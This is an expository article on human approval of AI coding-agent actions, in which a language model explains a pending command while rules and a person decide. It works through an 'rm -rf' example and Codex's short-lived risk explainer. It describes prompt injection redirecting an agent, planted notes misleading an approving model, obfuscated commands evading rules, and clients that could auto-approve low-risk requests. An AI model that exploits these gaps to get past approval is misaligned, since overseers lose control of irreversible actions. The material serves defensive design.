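# Language-model explanations in human approval of AI agent actions

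## How an agent's action comes to need approval

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by running commands or calling tools. It may edit files, query a database or send data over a network, and some of these actions are irreversible. Agent software therefore often stops before a risky action and shows an approval prompt, which asks a person, the human reviewer, to allow or refuse the action. In coding tools, the action is often a line of shell commands, and many reviewers cannot read such commands with confidence.

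One remedy is to have a language model describe the pending action in plain words, while fixed rules and the reviewer decide whether it runs. Some who disagree with this approach would let a model approve or block the action, and others would show the reviewer the action itself instead of a model's description. All three approaches use the same sequence of parts.

### From proposal to log

Suppose a developer asks an agent to free disk space. The agent works inside one project directory, its workspace, and proposes the command `rm -rf ./build ../shared-cache`. `rm` deletes files, and the options `-rf` make it delete whole directories without asking for confirmation. `./build` is inside the workspace and holds compiled output, which the developer can regenerate. The two dots in `../shared-cache` refer to the directory one level up, so the cache is outside the workspace, and other projects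 may be using it.

So far nothing has happened on the disk. A model only produces text, and a tool call is text in a fixed format that gives the name of a tool (here the shell) and its arguments (here the command). Whether anything executes depends on the program around the model. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe an agent runtime they built around this separation between what a model proposes and what the host application authorizes.

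The proposal goes first to a gate: ordinary code that applies fixed rules and returns allow, deny or ask a person. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) has a compact definition of a narrower kind of gate, a function

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

that calls no language model and writes nothing. Adding "ask" to the possible results gives the gate of an approval flow. The same input always produces the same result, so anyone can read the rules and work out in advance what will happen to a given command. On the other hand, a gate responds only to what its rules mention. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, warns users that its shell rules match the text of a command and are no security boundary around the program that the command runs.

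Rules can conflict, so their order matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate pattern, which checks deny rules first, then allow rules, and sends any remaining action to a person. The designer sorts actions by whether they can be reversed and how much damage a mistake would do. Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. If a user denies all `aws` commands and then allows `aws s3 ls`, Claude Code still blocks `aws s3 ls`.

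Products differ in what triggers an approval prompt. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a beta feature of the software-development platform, has one of the simplest schemes. It classes tools as read, write or delete. By default, read tools run without approval, while write and delete tools require it. An administrator can set any tool to Always Allow, Always Ask or Always Deny, and Always Deny hides the tool from the agent. Rules like these require approval for deletions in any directory, so the cleanup command would trigger a prompt even if it named only `./build`.

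In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the need for approval depends more on where an action takes effect. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers. The operating system enforces a sandbox that limits what a command can touch, typically to files in the workspace and with no network access. An approval policy determines when the agent has to stop and ask. With the standard preset, Codex edits files and runs commands in the workspace freely, but asks before it edits anything outside or uses the network. Claude Code's acceptEdits mode has a similar boundary. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists `rm` among the commands that run unprompted in that mode, but only on paths inside the working directory or directories that the user has added. Either product would run `rm -rf ./build` without asking, but would ask before running `rm -rf ../shared-cache`.

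Sandboxing and approval are separate controls, and a user can have one without the other. In VS Code, the code editor covered by Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, an enabled sandbox still restricts the terminal after a user switches off every approval prompt, but it does not cover all other tools.

A system also needs a way to handle failures in the rules themselves. GitLab's fails closed, meaning that it refuses the action when a check errs or times out. If the service that resolves the rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* fail open. When one crashes, the surrounding software records the error and lets the call through, so that a bug in a gate does not block legitimate work. Letting the call through is harder to defend when it would delete a directory. When Claude Code cannot parse a command, it sends the command to the person.

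When the gate returns ask, the action waits and the approval prompt appears. GitLab's version is a card with the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), guidance from the design system of Amazon Web Services, recommends a more detailed prompt. A command too long for the title appears in full in a code block, parameters sit in a section that the reviewer can expand, and a selector sets how long the permission lasts: this time, this chat, or always. Irreversible actions also need a typed confirmation or a warning that lists the affected resources. The guidance advises designers not to preselect the approve button for anything risky. If nobody answers, the request expires and the agent reports that nothing ran.

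A reviewer's answer can affect more than the pending action. When a Claude Code user picks "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command, the tool saves a new allow rule, and later commands that match it run without a prompt. A reviewer who refuses can add a comment, which the agent receives as the reason before it continues. This helps with the cleanup command, because the prompt covers the whole line and the reviewer cannot approve only part of it. To keep the cache, the reviewer has to refuse, explain why, and let the agent propose `rm -rf ./build` alone.

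After a reviewer approves a command, the executor should run exactly the command the reviewer saw. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a procedure in which the runtime saves the tool's name and parameters as a snapshot, sends the request to the approver, and resumes from that snapshot after approval. This prevents the parameters from changing during the review. The agent can do other work in the meantime.

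The last part is a log. If the user turns on telemetry, Codex records an event for each tool decision, including whether the call was approved or denied and whether configuration or a user made the choice. Such records guard against a failure Jin and colleagues describe, in which something breaks and the host cannot determine which tool call or decision caused it. The log would show that a user approved the cleanup command, but not whether the user had read as far as `../shared-cache`.

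### Where a language model can enter

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. This distinction helps place a model within the flow. The important question is whether the model belongs to the decision path, which consists of every component whose output can, without a person acting on that output, change whether an action runs. This path always includes the gate. A model can take any of four roles, only some of which put it in the decision path.

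The simplest setup uses no language model other than the agent itself. The reviewer sees either the bare command or a rendering of it, which is a description that fixed code computes from the action, such as a list of the full paths that the command would delete.

An explainer describes the pending action to the reviewer but doesn't decide whether to approve it. If the explainer crashes or produces nonsense, the gate returns the same result and the person still has to answer. According to Anthropic, Claude Code versions before 2.1.257 showed a model-generated explanation of a command when the user pressed Ctrl+E at a shell prompt. GitHub (2026) announced an experimental VS Code feature that adds an AI-generated risk level and a short safety explanation to terminal confirmations. A risk level is closer to a recommendation than a plain description is, but the person still has to decide.

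A user on the forum of Cursor, another AI code editor, was tired of approving "opaque one-liners". In the request *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, the user asked for an explanation of what each flag and path does, when each step of a chained command runs, and common ways the command might fail.

A model can also act as a check that may only add caution. Rank the gate's possible results from lenient to strict, allow < ask < deny, and let the flow take the stricter of two verdicts:

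result = max(gate, check)

If either the gate or the check returns ask and the other returns allow, a person gets a prompt. The check is part of the decision path because it can stop an action without involving a person, but it can never start one. Hooks in Claude Code, which are scripts that a developer attaches to run before tool calls, are similar to this arrangement, and a developer could put a model inside one. A hook can deny a call outright, but a hook that returns allow cannot override a deny rule or an ask rule. The match is imperfect because a hook that returns allow can skip the ordinary prompt that appears when no rule covers the call.

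A model that approves actions has the most power, because its output allows or blocks the action and no person has to see it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Auto mode has been the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions since version 2.1.283. Codex sends approval requests to a person by default, but the user can configure it to send them to a reviewing agent instead. VS Code has an option where a model reviews tool calls and those it does not approve go to the user.

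Agent narration, the acting agent's own description of what it is about to do, may look identical on screen to an explainer's output, so readers of a prompt can easily mistake it for an explainer's work. Anthropic's sample prompt for Claude Code shows the phrase "Run the test suite" with the command `npm test`, but has no label to show whether the agent, another model or fixed code produced the phrase.

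The origin matters because of prompt injection, in which text in material an agent reads acts on the model as if it were an instruction. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* lists files, tool outputs and web pages as places where such text can appear. Once injected text has redirected an agent, the same process produces both the agent's command and its explanation, so the explanation is no check on the command. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* therefore advises reviewing the actual tool inputs and not only the agent's explanation.

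An independent explainer is a separate model call that works from the command rather than from the agent's account of it. Independence comes in degrees. The Cursor request was also for a note on intent, relating the command to the agent's current task, which no model can derive from the command alone. The intent has to come from the developer's instructions or the agent's transcript, and an explainer that uses the transcript is partly repeating the agent's own account.

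### The cleanup command at the prompt

Suppose the flow includes an explainer that describes the cleanup command as "Deletes build output to free disk space". This description is true of `./build` but omits `../shared-cache`.

| Component | Input | Output | Information it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The task, and whatever files and command output it has read | `rm -rf ./build ../shared-cache` | Possibly, who else uses the cache |
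| Gate | The command and the workspace boundary | Ask, because `../shared-cache` lies outside | What either directory holds |
| Explainer | The command and the task | "Deletes build output to free disk space" | The gate's reason for asking, unless the designer passes it on |
| Human reviewer | The explanation, the command and the buttons | Allow or refuse | The gate's reason, unless the prompt shows it |
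| Executor | The approved command | Both directories deleted | Everything except the command |

The gate returned "ask" because one path crossed the workspace boundary. The system already has this reason, and it is the fact the reviewer most needs, but a prompt might not show it. Claude Code's sample prompt shows only the line "This command requires approval".

A reviewer who reads only the explanation won't learn that a second directory will be deleted, or that other projects may also use it. Checking the explanation for false statements wouldn't help, because it contains none. The deletion might be harmless, since programs can usually rebuild a cache given some time, or it might break a job that a colleague is running. The explanation gives the reviewer no reason to consider this, but the command at least shows a path the reviewer could ask about.

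Explanation bias is the influence of an explanation on the reviewer's decision, whether or not the explanation is right. For example, a reviewer who would have hesitated over the command alone reads "build output" and leans towards allowing it. This can happen even if the reviewer looks at the paths. Automation bias is following an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, as when the reviewer accepts the explanation without looking at the paths. Automation complacency is the decline in checking that develops over time when a system has usually been right. After forty accurate explanations, for instance, the reviewer may approve the forty-first command without reading it.

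## The case for a model that explains and does not decide

A clerk who asks "can we pay this invoice?" wants an answer in words, with a reason. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) write in *Hybrid AI Patterns* that the model "speaks the clerk's language but should not decide". Fixed rules determine the answer, and the model puts it into words. In agent approvals, a person decides what the rules leave open.

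The arguments for having a model explain but not decide are mostly about what happens when the model is wrong, and whether anyone can find out afterwards. They apply even if models usually judge well. On a simple document-review case, Handschuh and colleagues found that a model alone answered correctly in all 12 runs, at 0.28 cents per case, compared with 0.72 cents for a model combined with rules.

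### A shared source of error

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance for people who build agents, warns that risk classification "can't rely on an LLM exposed to the same untrusted content" as the request. AWS therefore treats deterministic logic, such as a policy engine, as the authority on how risky an action is. A model's classification may serve as an optional input, which a deterministic layer checks again.

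Suppose a note in the project says that anyone may delete the shared cache. The agent reads the note and proposes `rm -rf ./build ../shared-cache`. A model deciding whether to approve the command reads the same note and finds the deletion justified. This could happen with a planted note or one that is three years out of date. A gate that only compares paths with the workspace boundary doesn't read the note, so it returns `ask` in both cases.

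This argument is sound but limited. It depends on what the second model reads, since a model that sees only the command and the developer's own instructions shares fewer sources of error with the agent. It also applies to explainers. An explainer that has read the note may write "Deletes build output and a disposable cache", and the reviewer may believe it. AWS recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning chain and data sources, which would also expose them to the note. Separating explanation from decision does ensure that a person reviews the action before it runs, and that person may happen to know that a colleague's job uses the cache.

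### Decisions that an auditor can reproduce

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue from auditing. They define a policy as a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity, P the steps it has taken so far, s* the action it proposes, and Σ the facts that the organisation tracks across all its agents. The output is the probability that the action would violate the policy. Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic. If the same inputs could produce different outputs, an auditor who reran a logged decision might get another answer, and nobody could verify the log. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, and two of its authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that develops such a policy engine.

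According to a footnote in the paper, developers like to use one agent to evaluate another, and the evaluating call counts as one more step in P. Once the model's verdict is in the log, whatever fixed code does with it is reproducible again. Handschuh and colleagues' software similarly stores every model answer with its date, model and messages, and replays that answer when someone repeats the run. An auditor can then confirm that a rule turned the word "safe" into an approval, but cannot derive "safe" from the command.

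The same is true of people, since a reviewer may refuse on Monday what they allowed on Friday, and no log makes that decision reproducible. The argument therefore supports a fixed and recorded rule about whose answer counts, but by itself it gives no reason to prefer a person's answer to a model's.

Repeatability doesn't make a rule correct either, but a fixed rule fails the same way each time, so someone can find the failure and repair it. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* announces a mode in which a classifier reviews the agent's calls. It describes the classifier as non-deterministic and a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and advises users who want strict control to keep a list of allowed commands and approve the rest themselves. Microsoft gives nearly the same warning about VS Code's terminal approval rules, which involve no model. The parser may miss part of a compound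 command, it reads commands for other shells using bash grammar, and obfuscated commands can evade the rules.

### A person who answers for the action

AWS wants every approval logged with the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the response, the operation and the decision. Kaptein and colleagues connect approval to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems and intervene. An agent that cleans up files on a developer's laptop probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but the idea behind the article still applies, and if a deletion goes wrong, it should be one that a person chose.

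But a person who switches on an approving model can also be named as responsible. AWS makes a related point about saved approvals, which move human judgement from each action to the moment of the grant. Turning on an approving model does this for a much larger set of actions. The argument for separation therefore needs a stronger premise, that somebody should answer for each individual action and not just for the policy that allowed it. That seems reasonable for irreversible actions and excessive for most others.

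Recording who approved an action also means little if that person could not have known what they were approving. Kaptein and colleagues doubt that a reviewer facing "a wall of context under time pressure" provides real oversight. If the model's explanation of the cleanup command leaves out the cache, the log will still show that the developer approved deleting it. Separating explanation from decision then leaves the developer responsible for the model's omission.

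### Commands that reviewers cannot read

*Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, written by a Cursor user, describes how, without help, the user has to stop work, look up each part of the command elsewhere, and guess whether the whole chain does what they intended.

Vendors expect this reader to check commands closely. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* tells users to verify that a command has no unexpected flags and that its paths, including the targets of symlinks (file-system entries that point to other locations), lie within the expected directories. A reviewer of the cleanup command has to know what `..` and `-f` mean, and cannot tell from the command whether a path is a symlink.

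The other arguments are reasons to keep a model from deciding, while this one is a reason to have an explainer at all. It shows that reviewers need help, but not that a model's prose is the best help. Handschuh and colleagues prefer fixed templates wherever the designer knows the audience and the wording. A prompt about deleting files may be such a case, since ordinary code can resolve the paths and list them. The need for a model is clearer when a command chains several unfamiliar tools. Microsoft tells reviewers to check commands, paths, URLs and accounts against the task, but they can do this only if they understand what they are reading.

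### Binding the explanation to the rules

*Hybrid AI Patterns* is a catalogue of thirteen ways to couple a language model with executable rules. Handschuh and colleagues at the University of St. Gallen drew most of the patterns from applications of their own rule engine, FrameX. They also list invariants, which are conditions that every pattern must satisfy.

The engine always treats model text as data. A rule issues a request, a program beside the engine calls the model, and the answer comes back as a dated record that other rules can read. The engine never runs model-written rules or code unchecked. Rules always determine whether a statement counts, which step comes next and when a task is complete. If a model returns "approved", the word has no effect until a rule gives it one.

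A designer could technically satisfy both with a single rule that copies the model's verdict. A further invariant prevents this by counting a statement only when the rules can check the evidence for it, such as a quotation that appears in the source. The model's confidence is stored as a number but does not count as evidence.

Model as Translator is the pattern closest to an explainer. The model turns a person's question into one of a fixed list of requests. The rules produce an answer and a proof, which is the chain of facts and rules that led to the answer. The model then puts the result into words, and the program checks the reply for the rules' decision word and does not count a reply without it.

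The gate returns "ask" for the cleanup command, so suppose the program requires the explanation to contain the phrase "approval required". The explanation "Deletes build output to free disk space" fails the test. "Approval required: deletes build output to free disk space" passes, although it still omits the second directory, because the test checks the verdict but not the reason. The test can also miss a wrong verdict, since "no approval required" contains the phrase too. Handschuh and colleagues describe the same problem with "admitted" and "not admitted". Where one decision word contains another, they recommend also asking the model for the decision in a separate field and checking that field for an exact match.

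They describe two stronger arrangements:

- In a read-back check, a different model, or the same one with a different prompt, sees only the finished text and lists the facts in it. Rules compare the list with the facts that the text was meant to state. For the cleanup command the list would have one directory where the gate's record has two, so the program would discard the sentence. Handschuh and colleagues have not built this check in FrameX. They cite a hackathon project in which a second reader cut the share of instructions with a changed meaning from 4.6% to 0.2% of 2,078.
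- In Model Selects, Rules Write, the model phrases the words around a gap and code inserts the value. The model cannot drop a path that it never handles. In another hackathon project, which used a weaker form of this pattern, a small model filled slots in civil-protection alerts. The official hazard term and all the facts appeared word for word in 99% of 120 alerts, against 45% when the same model translated freely.

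When code inserts the paths, most of the reliability comes from the code's rendering, and the model contributes little beyond the phrasing. Rejecting any prose that adds facts the proof lacks, as Handschuh and colleagues want to do, would also lose useful information. The gate's proof doesn't include who uses the cache, so a strict check would remove "other projects may depend on this directory", perhaps the most useful sentence an explainer could write.

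### A model that can only tighten

Some of that knowledge can enter through a check that may add caution but never remove it. Handschuh and colleagues work out this arrangement in their Fail-Safe Union. In their example, a payment desk has three outcomes, ranked release < hold < block. Rules check the payment limit and the blocked accounts, while a model reads the purpose line, where a fraudster may be pressing the clerk to hurry. The highest-ranked verdict from either source becomes the outcome, and the program records which source set it.

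If the call to the model fails, or the reply is a word outside the ranking, the program records the model's verdict as "hold". This is easy to get wrong. Handschuh and colleagues found a hackathon system that recorded a yes when it could not reach the model. They also describe a milder variant, in which the rules' verdict stands if the call fails, for cases where holding everything during an outage would do more harm than letting through what the rules alone miss.

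Suppose the gate allows deletions inside the workspace and asks about the rest. The pattern then gives these results:

| Command | Gate | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf ./build` | allow | allow | allow |
| `rm -rf ./build` | allow | ask: the folder holds the only copy of a release | ask |
| `rm -rf ./build` | allow | no answer | ask |
| `rm -rf ./build ../shared-cache` | ask | allow | ask |
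| `rm -rf ./build ../shared-cache` | ask | deny | deny |

If the out-of-date note about the cache misleads the model into a verdict of allow, the result is still ask. At worst, a misled model that is too lenient fails to make the outcome more cautious. In the last row, though, a model blocks an action and no person takes part. A designer who wants people to decide can limit the model to allow and ask, so that it can only call in the reviewer. This fits Handschuh and colleagues' conditions for the pattern, which include that the cautious outcome is not final. They advise against the pattern where caution itself does harm, such as when an emergency call is withheld.

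The evidence for the pattern comes from a hackathon project that paid invoices using a small model, Apertus v1.5 8B. Of its 500 synthetic invoices, 300 should not have been paid. The system paid 178 of these with the model alone and 89 with code checks alone. When either the model or the checks could hold an invoice, it paid none of them, but it held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. If the model and the checks had erred independently, about 53 bad invoices would have passed both (300 × 178/300 × 89/300), so their mistakes fell largely on different invoices.

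The zero probably overstates how well the union catches bad invoices. In a blind test that the project ran before its developers added later checks, 29 of 600 bad invoices were paid under the union, compared with 337 under the model alone and 174 under the code alone. Handschuh and colleagues took all these figures from the project's files and did not rerun the tests. Results from a small model on invented invoices are also weak evidence about how today's strongest models would perform on shell commands. The increase in held cases should carry over better, since each new source adds its own false alarms.

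### Are fixed rules too coarse?

One objection is that a rule cannot account for the situation. Anthropic describes shell rules as fragile when they try to constrain a command's arguments. Its example is a rule meant to allow `curl`, a program that fetches web addresses, only for GitHub. The rule fails to match if the address begins with `https` instead of `http`, or if an option comes before the address, so the user still gets a prompt for a command the rule was meant to allow.

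Kaptein and colleagues answer that a fixed rule can still use context. Reading a database and sending an email are each harmless, but a read followed by an email to an outsider may be a leak. One of their example policies records the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has accessed. If the agent then tries to send anything outside, the policy returns that level divided by the maximum, so level 3 on a scale of 4 gives 0.75. The policy uses no model and needs only a small running record. A gate for the cleanup command could likewise record which directories the agent created in this session and allow the agent to delete those.

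Adding rules has a price, which appears when a system combines their scores. Kaptein and colleagues use

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

for the probability that an action violates at least one policy. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give v = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, which may be enough to stop an action that none of them would stop alone. The formula also treats the policies as independent, and policies about the same action often won't be. In Kyvvu's own engine the scores are indications of severity, which nobody has yet calibrated against real violations.

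Some context appears only in the developer's messages, which path rules don't take into account. If the developer wrote an hour ago "keep the cache until Friday", a tighten-only model can read the message and raise allow to ask. If the developer wrote "delete the shared cache too", the same model cannot lower ask to allow, so the developer gets a prompt about an action they have already requested. The separation view therefore works well where rules are too lenient, but it leaves unneeded prompts in place where rules are too strict. Those prompts are the main thing an approving model could remove.

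### Does asking a person only move the problem?

The other objection is to those prompts. A rule that always returns "ask" leaves every decision to someone with less time to make it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that if every file write and shell command needs approval, a developer cannot start a large task and walk away, and that some developers respond by skipping permission checks altogether.

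AWS also warns that sending every action to review produces rubber-stamp approvals, though it gives no measurements. To reduce approval requests, its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run without approval, medium-risk actions run with a notification to an operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. The designer writes the tiers as policies that the system enforces before the agent can act. An automated first pass also filters out policy violations, so people see mostly the ambiguous cases.

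Saving approvals further reduces the number of prompts. AWS would limit each saved approval to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, and would either exclude the riskiest operations or make the reviewer reconfirm them periodically.

Kaptein and colleagues similarly treat human approval as a step that a governance system can call on. For them, the main difficulty is deciding when to call on it and what to show the reviewer. This is a fair reply to the objection, but tiers keep the number of prompts low only if the rules can distinguish routine actions from dangerous ones. Where they can't, the designer has to choose between more prompts and more risk. The choice is easy for the cleanup command, because answering a prompt takes a few seconds and redoing a colleague's lost work may take a day.

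### The arrangement in current products

Few products fully separate explaining an action from deciding whether to approve it. Among developer tools, the closest is GitHub's experimental feature that adds a risk level and explanation to terminal confirmations in VS Code. It fits best under Manual permissions, VS Code's default, and less well under Assisted permissions, where a model considers whether to approve an action before the user does.

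Alpacon, a product that controls privileged access to servers, began including its engine's risk assessment in approval requests in August 2026. In *Product update*, Baek (2026) writes for the vendor that the engine "provides the context; a human still makes the final call" on commands routed for approval. Baek doesn't say whether the engine is a language model. The engine also keeps routine commands out of the approval queue, so it helps decide which commands a human reviews.

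In Cursor's Auto-review mode, the classifier helps decide whether a call runs. When it blocks a call, the agent can try another approach, and according to Cursor, the user gets an approval prompt if the agent still judges the action sensible. The prompt shows the classifier's reason for pausing. A reply to the request for an "Explain" button, apparently from Cursor's staff, confirmed that the approval card does not describe what the command does and suggested pasting the command into a separate chat.

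## How the separation is built

The reply on Cursor's forum suggested pasting a command into a separate chat. OpenAI automated roughly that procedure in Codex in late 2025. Traut (2025) submitted the code on 24 October as pull request 5536, *Added model summary and risk assessment for commands that violate sandbox policy*. A pull request is a set of changes that other developers can review before it becomes part of the program. The experimental feature ran only if the user switched it on in the configuration. OpenAI removed it 47 days later.

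Codex's source code is public, so anyone can trace the explainer's output from the model call to the places that use it. The code shows what a designer must get right to keep an explainer out of the decision, but it also has some gaps.

### A blocked command, step by step

Suppose Codex runs the cleanup command, `rm -rf ./build ../shared-cache`, inside its sandbox. `rm` processes its arguments in order, so it first deletes `./build`, which the sandbox permits, and then fails on `../shared-cache`, which is outside the workspace. Codex could rerun the command without the sandbox, but it has to ask the user first unless the approval policy or an earlier approval lets it proceed without asking.

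Before it asks, Codex makes an extra call to the model that the user has configured for it. Fixed code fills in a template with the operating system, the sandbox policy, the directories involved, the working directory, the command (as a list of arguments and as one line) and the failure message. The call starts a new conversation without the agent's thread, "so the context in the existing thread doesn't influence the answer", as Traut puts it. The instructions cast the model as a security analyst and require an answer with these fields:

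- The description summarises the command's likely intent in at most two sentences and 500 characters.
- The risk level is low, medium or high. In the examples that the model receives, listing files is low, installing dependencies is medium and deleting data is high. If the model has too little information, it should choose the most cautious level that the evidence supports.
- The risk categories come from a fixed set of seven, including data deletion, data exfiltration (sending data out) and privilege escalation (gaining extra permissions). The model can pick several or none.

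Codex then opens the approval prompt. A "Summary" line contains the description, and a "Risk" line shows the level in green, cyan or red, followed by any categories. The full command appears below them. For the cleanup command, a good answer would be "Deletes the build directory and a shared cache outside the project", with the risk shown as HIGH in red, followed by the category data deletion. The user decides whether Codex runs the command again. If the model call fails or takes longer than five seconds, the prompt appears without the Summary and Risk lines.

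Passing on the failure message was a good choice because an error from `rm` normally includes the path it could not delete. That gives the explainer a reason to mention the cache, which the earlier explanation left out.

Part of the command has already run when the prompt appears, so `./build` no longer exists. Approval makes Codex run the whole line again. This does no harm here, since `-f` also makes `rm` ignore missing files. But if a script adds a line to a file and then fails to upload the file, a second run adds the line again. The explainer's instructions don't cover effects that have already happened.

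Traut changed the feature several times before removing it. The deleted code in Traut's *Removed experimental "command risk assessment" feature* (2025) shows the final version:

| | 24 October 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Reasoning effort (how much the model works through before answering) | The user's setting for Codex | Medium |
| Description | At most two sentences | One sentence |
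| Risk categories | Seven | None |
| Fetching files from trusted sources | Medium risk | Low risk |
| Commands explained | Those that the sandbox had blocked | Also those that needed approval before a first attempt |

### Where the risk level goes

An explainer has no direct role in approval only if no code turns its output into a verdict. This is easier to check in Codex because Traut introduced a new data type for the model's assessment, which older code could not have read. Anyone who wants to know what the assessment affects can search the changes for that type.

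Codex first uses the approval policy and any earlier approval to check whether it can skip asking the user. This check runs before the model call and doesn't take the model's assessment as an input. After the call, a function puts the assessment into the approval request, waits for the user's answer and acts on that answer, without branching on the risk level. The assessment is otherwise sent only to telemetry, the usage data that Codex records. The risk rating therefore doesn't determine whether Codex runs a command.

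The removal provides a second check on the separation. Traut deleted 703 lines and added 13. In the function that runs commands, he removed the model call and the field for its result but left the surrounding conditions unchanged. If the model had been approving commands, something else would have had to take over those decisions.

The table shows why the missing connection matters. Between the first and last versions, someone moved "fetching artifacts from trusted sources" from the medium-risk examples to the low-risk ones. That edit to a line of English could change a command's label from cyan to green. If Codex had skipped the prompt for low-risk commands, the same edit could have let downloads run without approval, and a developer reading the rules would have seen no change.

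However, Codex can guarantee this only inside its own program. It also sends approval requests to other software, through an app server for client programs and through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models with tools. These requests included the risk level as a separate field. A client could automatically approve any request marked low-risk, which would turn the explainer into an approving model without any change to Codex. There is no sign in the code that a client did this. A designer can make it less likely by sending outside programs only a sentence to display, which is harder to use in a rule than one of three fixed words.

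### What the explainer reads

Codex runs the explainer in a fresh conversation, so the out-of-date note about the cache doesn't reach it as long as the note appears only in the agent's thread.

Text from the program that just ran may still reach the explainer, because Codex builds the failure message from an error record that contains the command's output. The explainer also receives the command, which the agent wrote. The fresh conversation therefore makes the explainer independent of the agent's stated reasons, but not of everything the agent wrote or caused to appear.

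Because the explainer is independent of the agent, it must infer the "likely intent" without being given the developer's goal of freeing disk space. Its explanation might be that the agent is preparing a clean build, which is plausible but wrong. Fixed code could copy the developer's latest instruction into the template while still leaving out the agent's thread. The explainer could then compare the command with the request without relying on the agent's account.

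OpenAI made a similar choice for the approving model it later built for Codex. *guardian initial feedback / tweaks* (Cunningham, 2026) passes on the real reasons for a retry but does not include the agent's own justification as raw retry context.

The reviewer may still see the agent's justification, even though the explainer doesn't. Codex's prompt has a "Reason" line that shows why the command needs approval, or the agent's justification if Codex has no such reason to display. In the final version, which also explained commands before a first attempt, the justification could therefore appear directly above the explainer's summary. The labels "Reason" and "Summary" don't show who wrote each line. If the two agree, the reviewer may take them for two independent opinions, although one comes from the agent asking for permission.

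The explainer's input also has to be true. The final version still described every command to the explainer as blocked by the sandbox, even commands that had not yet run because they were awaiting approval. A model could reasonably treat a block as a sign of danger, so the fixed code could have misled the explainer about the risk of those commands.

### What the explainer writes and does

Without a fixed format, a model could write several screens of text and push the command out of view. It could also write something that looks like part of the approval prompt. Codex discards an answer that it cannot parse or that contains an unknown risk level, and it labels the description.

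Traut set the 500-character limit in the schema, a description of the required format that Codex sends with the request. The code that reads the answer doesn't check its length, so the limit depends on the model service to enforce the schema. It would be safer for the code to check the length too and discard any answer that is too long. Cutting the answer off at 500 characters would be worse than discarding it, because the missing end might be the part about the cache.

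A short limit also forces the model to leave out some effects of a long command. One sentence is enough for two directories but not for a chain of ten commands, and the reviewer cannot tell from the sentence what is missing. For long commands, a designer could ask for one short line per step and have fixed code check that the number of lines matches the number of steps.

Codex gives the explainer an empty list of tools, so it can only return text. An explainer that could run commands would be a second agent, and its actions would need approval too. Injected text could make it act before the reviewer had answered. Without tools, injected text can at worst make the explanation misleading.

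An explainer without tools cannot look up how large the shared cache is, who last used it, or whether the path is a symlink. For a command such as `./cleanup.sh`, it receives only the script's name, not its contents. Fixed code can collect some of these facts and add them to the template. File sizes and resolved paths are fairly safe to add. A script's contents are more useful but may include text that misleads the model, so the designer gives up some independence to get a better description.

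### When the explanation is missing

Traut's code distinguishes four ways for the model call to fail: a timeout, an error from the model, an empty answer and an answer that Codex cannot parse. In each case, Codex shows the ordinary prompt. If the approval flow needed an explanation to continue, an outage at the model provider would stop every action that requires approval, and users would have a strong reason to switch approvals off.

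Model updates unintentionally tested this fallback. Traut wrote in a commit message on 25 November that recent updates had made the explainer time out "most of the time". The message is now in *Agent IDE* (2025), a copy of the Codex source code. When the explainer timed out, users got no summary or risk level, but they could still allow or refuse commands.

Users probably also had to wait for the approval prompt, because Codex didn't open it until the explainer had answered or timed out. At first, a timeout delayed the prompt by five seconds and left the user with no explanation. The fix raised the time limit, and by the final version a user could wait up to 15 seconds. The explainer couldn't control whether a command ran, but it determined when the user could answer. A program can avoid the delay by opening the prompt at once and adding the explanation when it arrives.

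The prompt should also say when an explanation is missing. In Codex, a prompt whose explanation had timed out looked the same as one with the feature switched off. A reviewer used to seeing red labels on dangerous commands could take a missing label as a sign that the command is safe. Displaying "No explanation available" would prevent that misunderstanding.

### The action and the logs

The reviewer can notice what the summary omits only if the exact action is on the screen. Codex's data format supports this, since an approval request must contain a command but may lack an assessment. The terminal prompt shows the full command below the summary, without the standard wrapper that starts the shell.

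File edits were an exception. When the sandbox blocked an edit and Codex asked to try again, the command field contained only the tool's name, `apply_patch`, not the changes. The explainer didn't run for these edits. If it had, the reviewer would have had nothing in the request to check its summary against. A program should therefore show an explanation only when it can also show the full action.

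An auditor may need to know what the reviewer had read before answering. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes agent telemetry as a way to audit what an agent did. The explainer's telemetry event was separate from the record of the user's decision and contained a call identifier, whether the explainer succeeded, the risk level, any categories and the time taken.

The logged event left out the description. If a colleague loses work because a command deleted the cache, the log may show that the explainer rated the command high risk and that the user approved it, but not whether the description mentioned the cache. Nobody can then tell whether the user ignored a warning or never received one. Storing the description would answer this, but descriptions can repeat passwords or other secrets from a command, so access to the log has to be limited.

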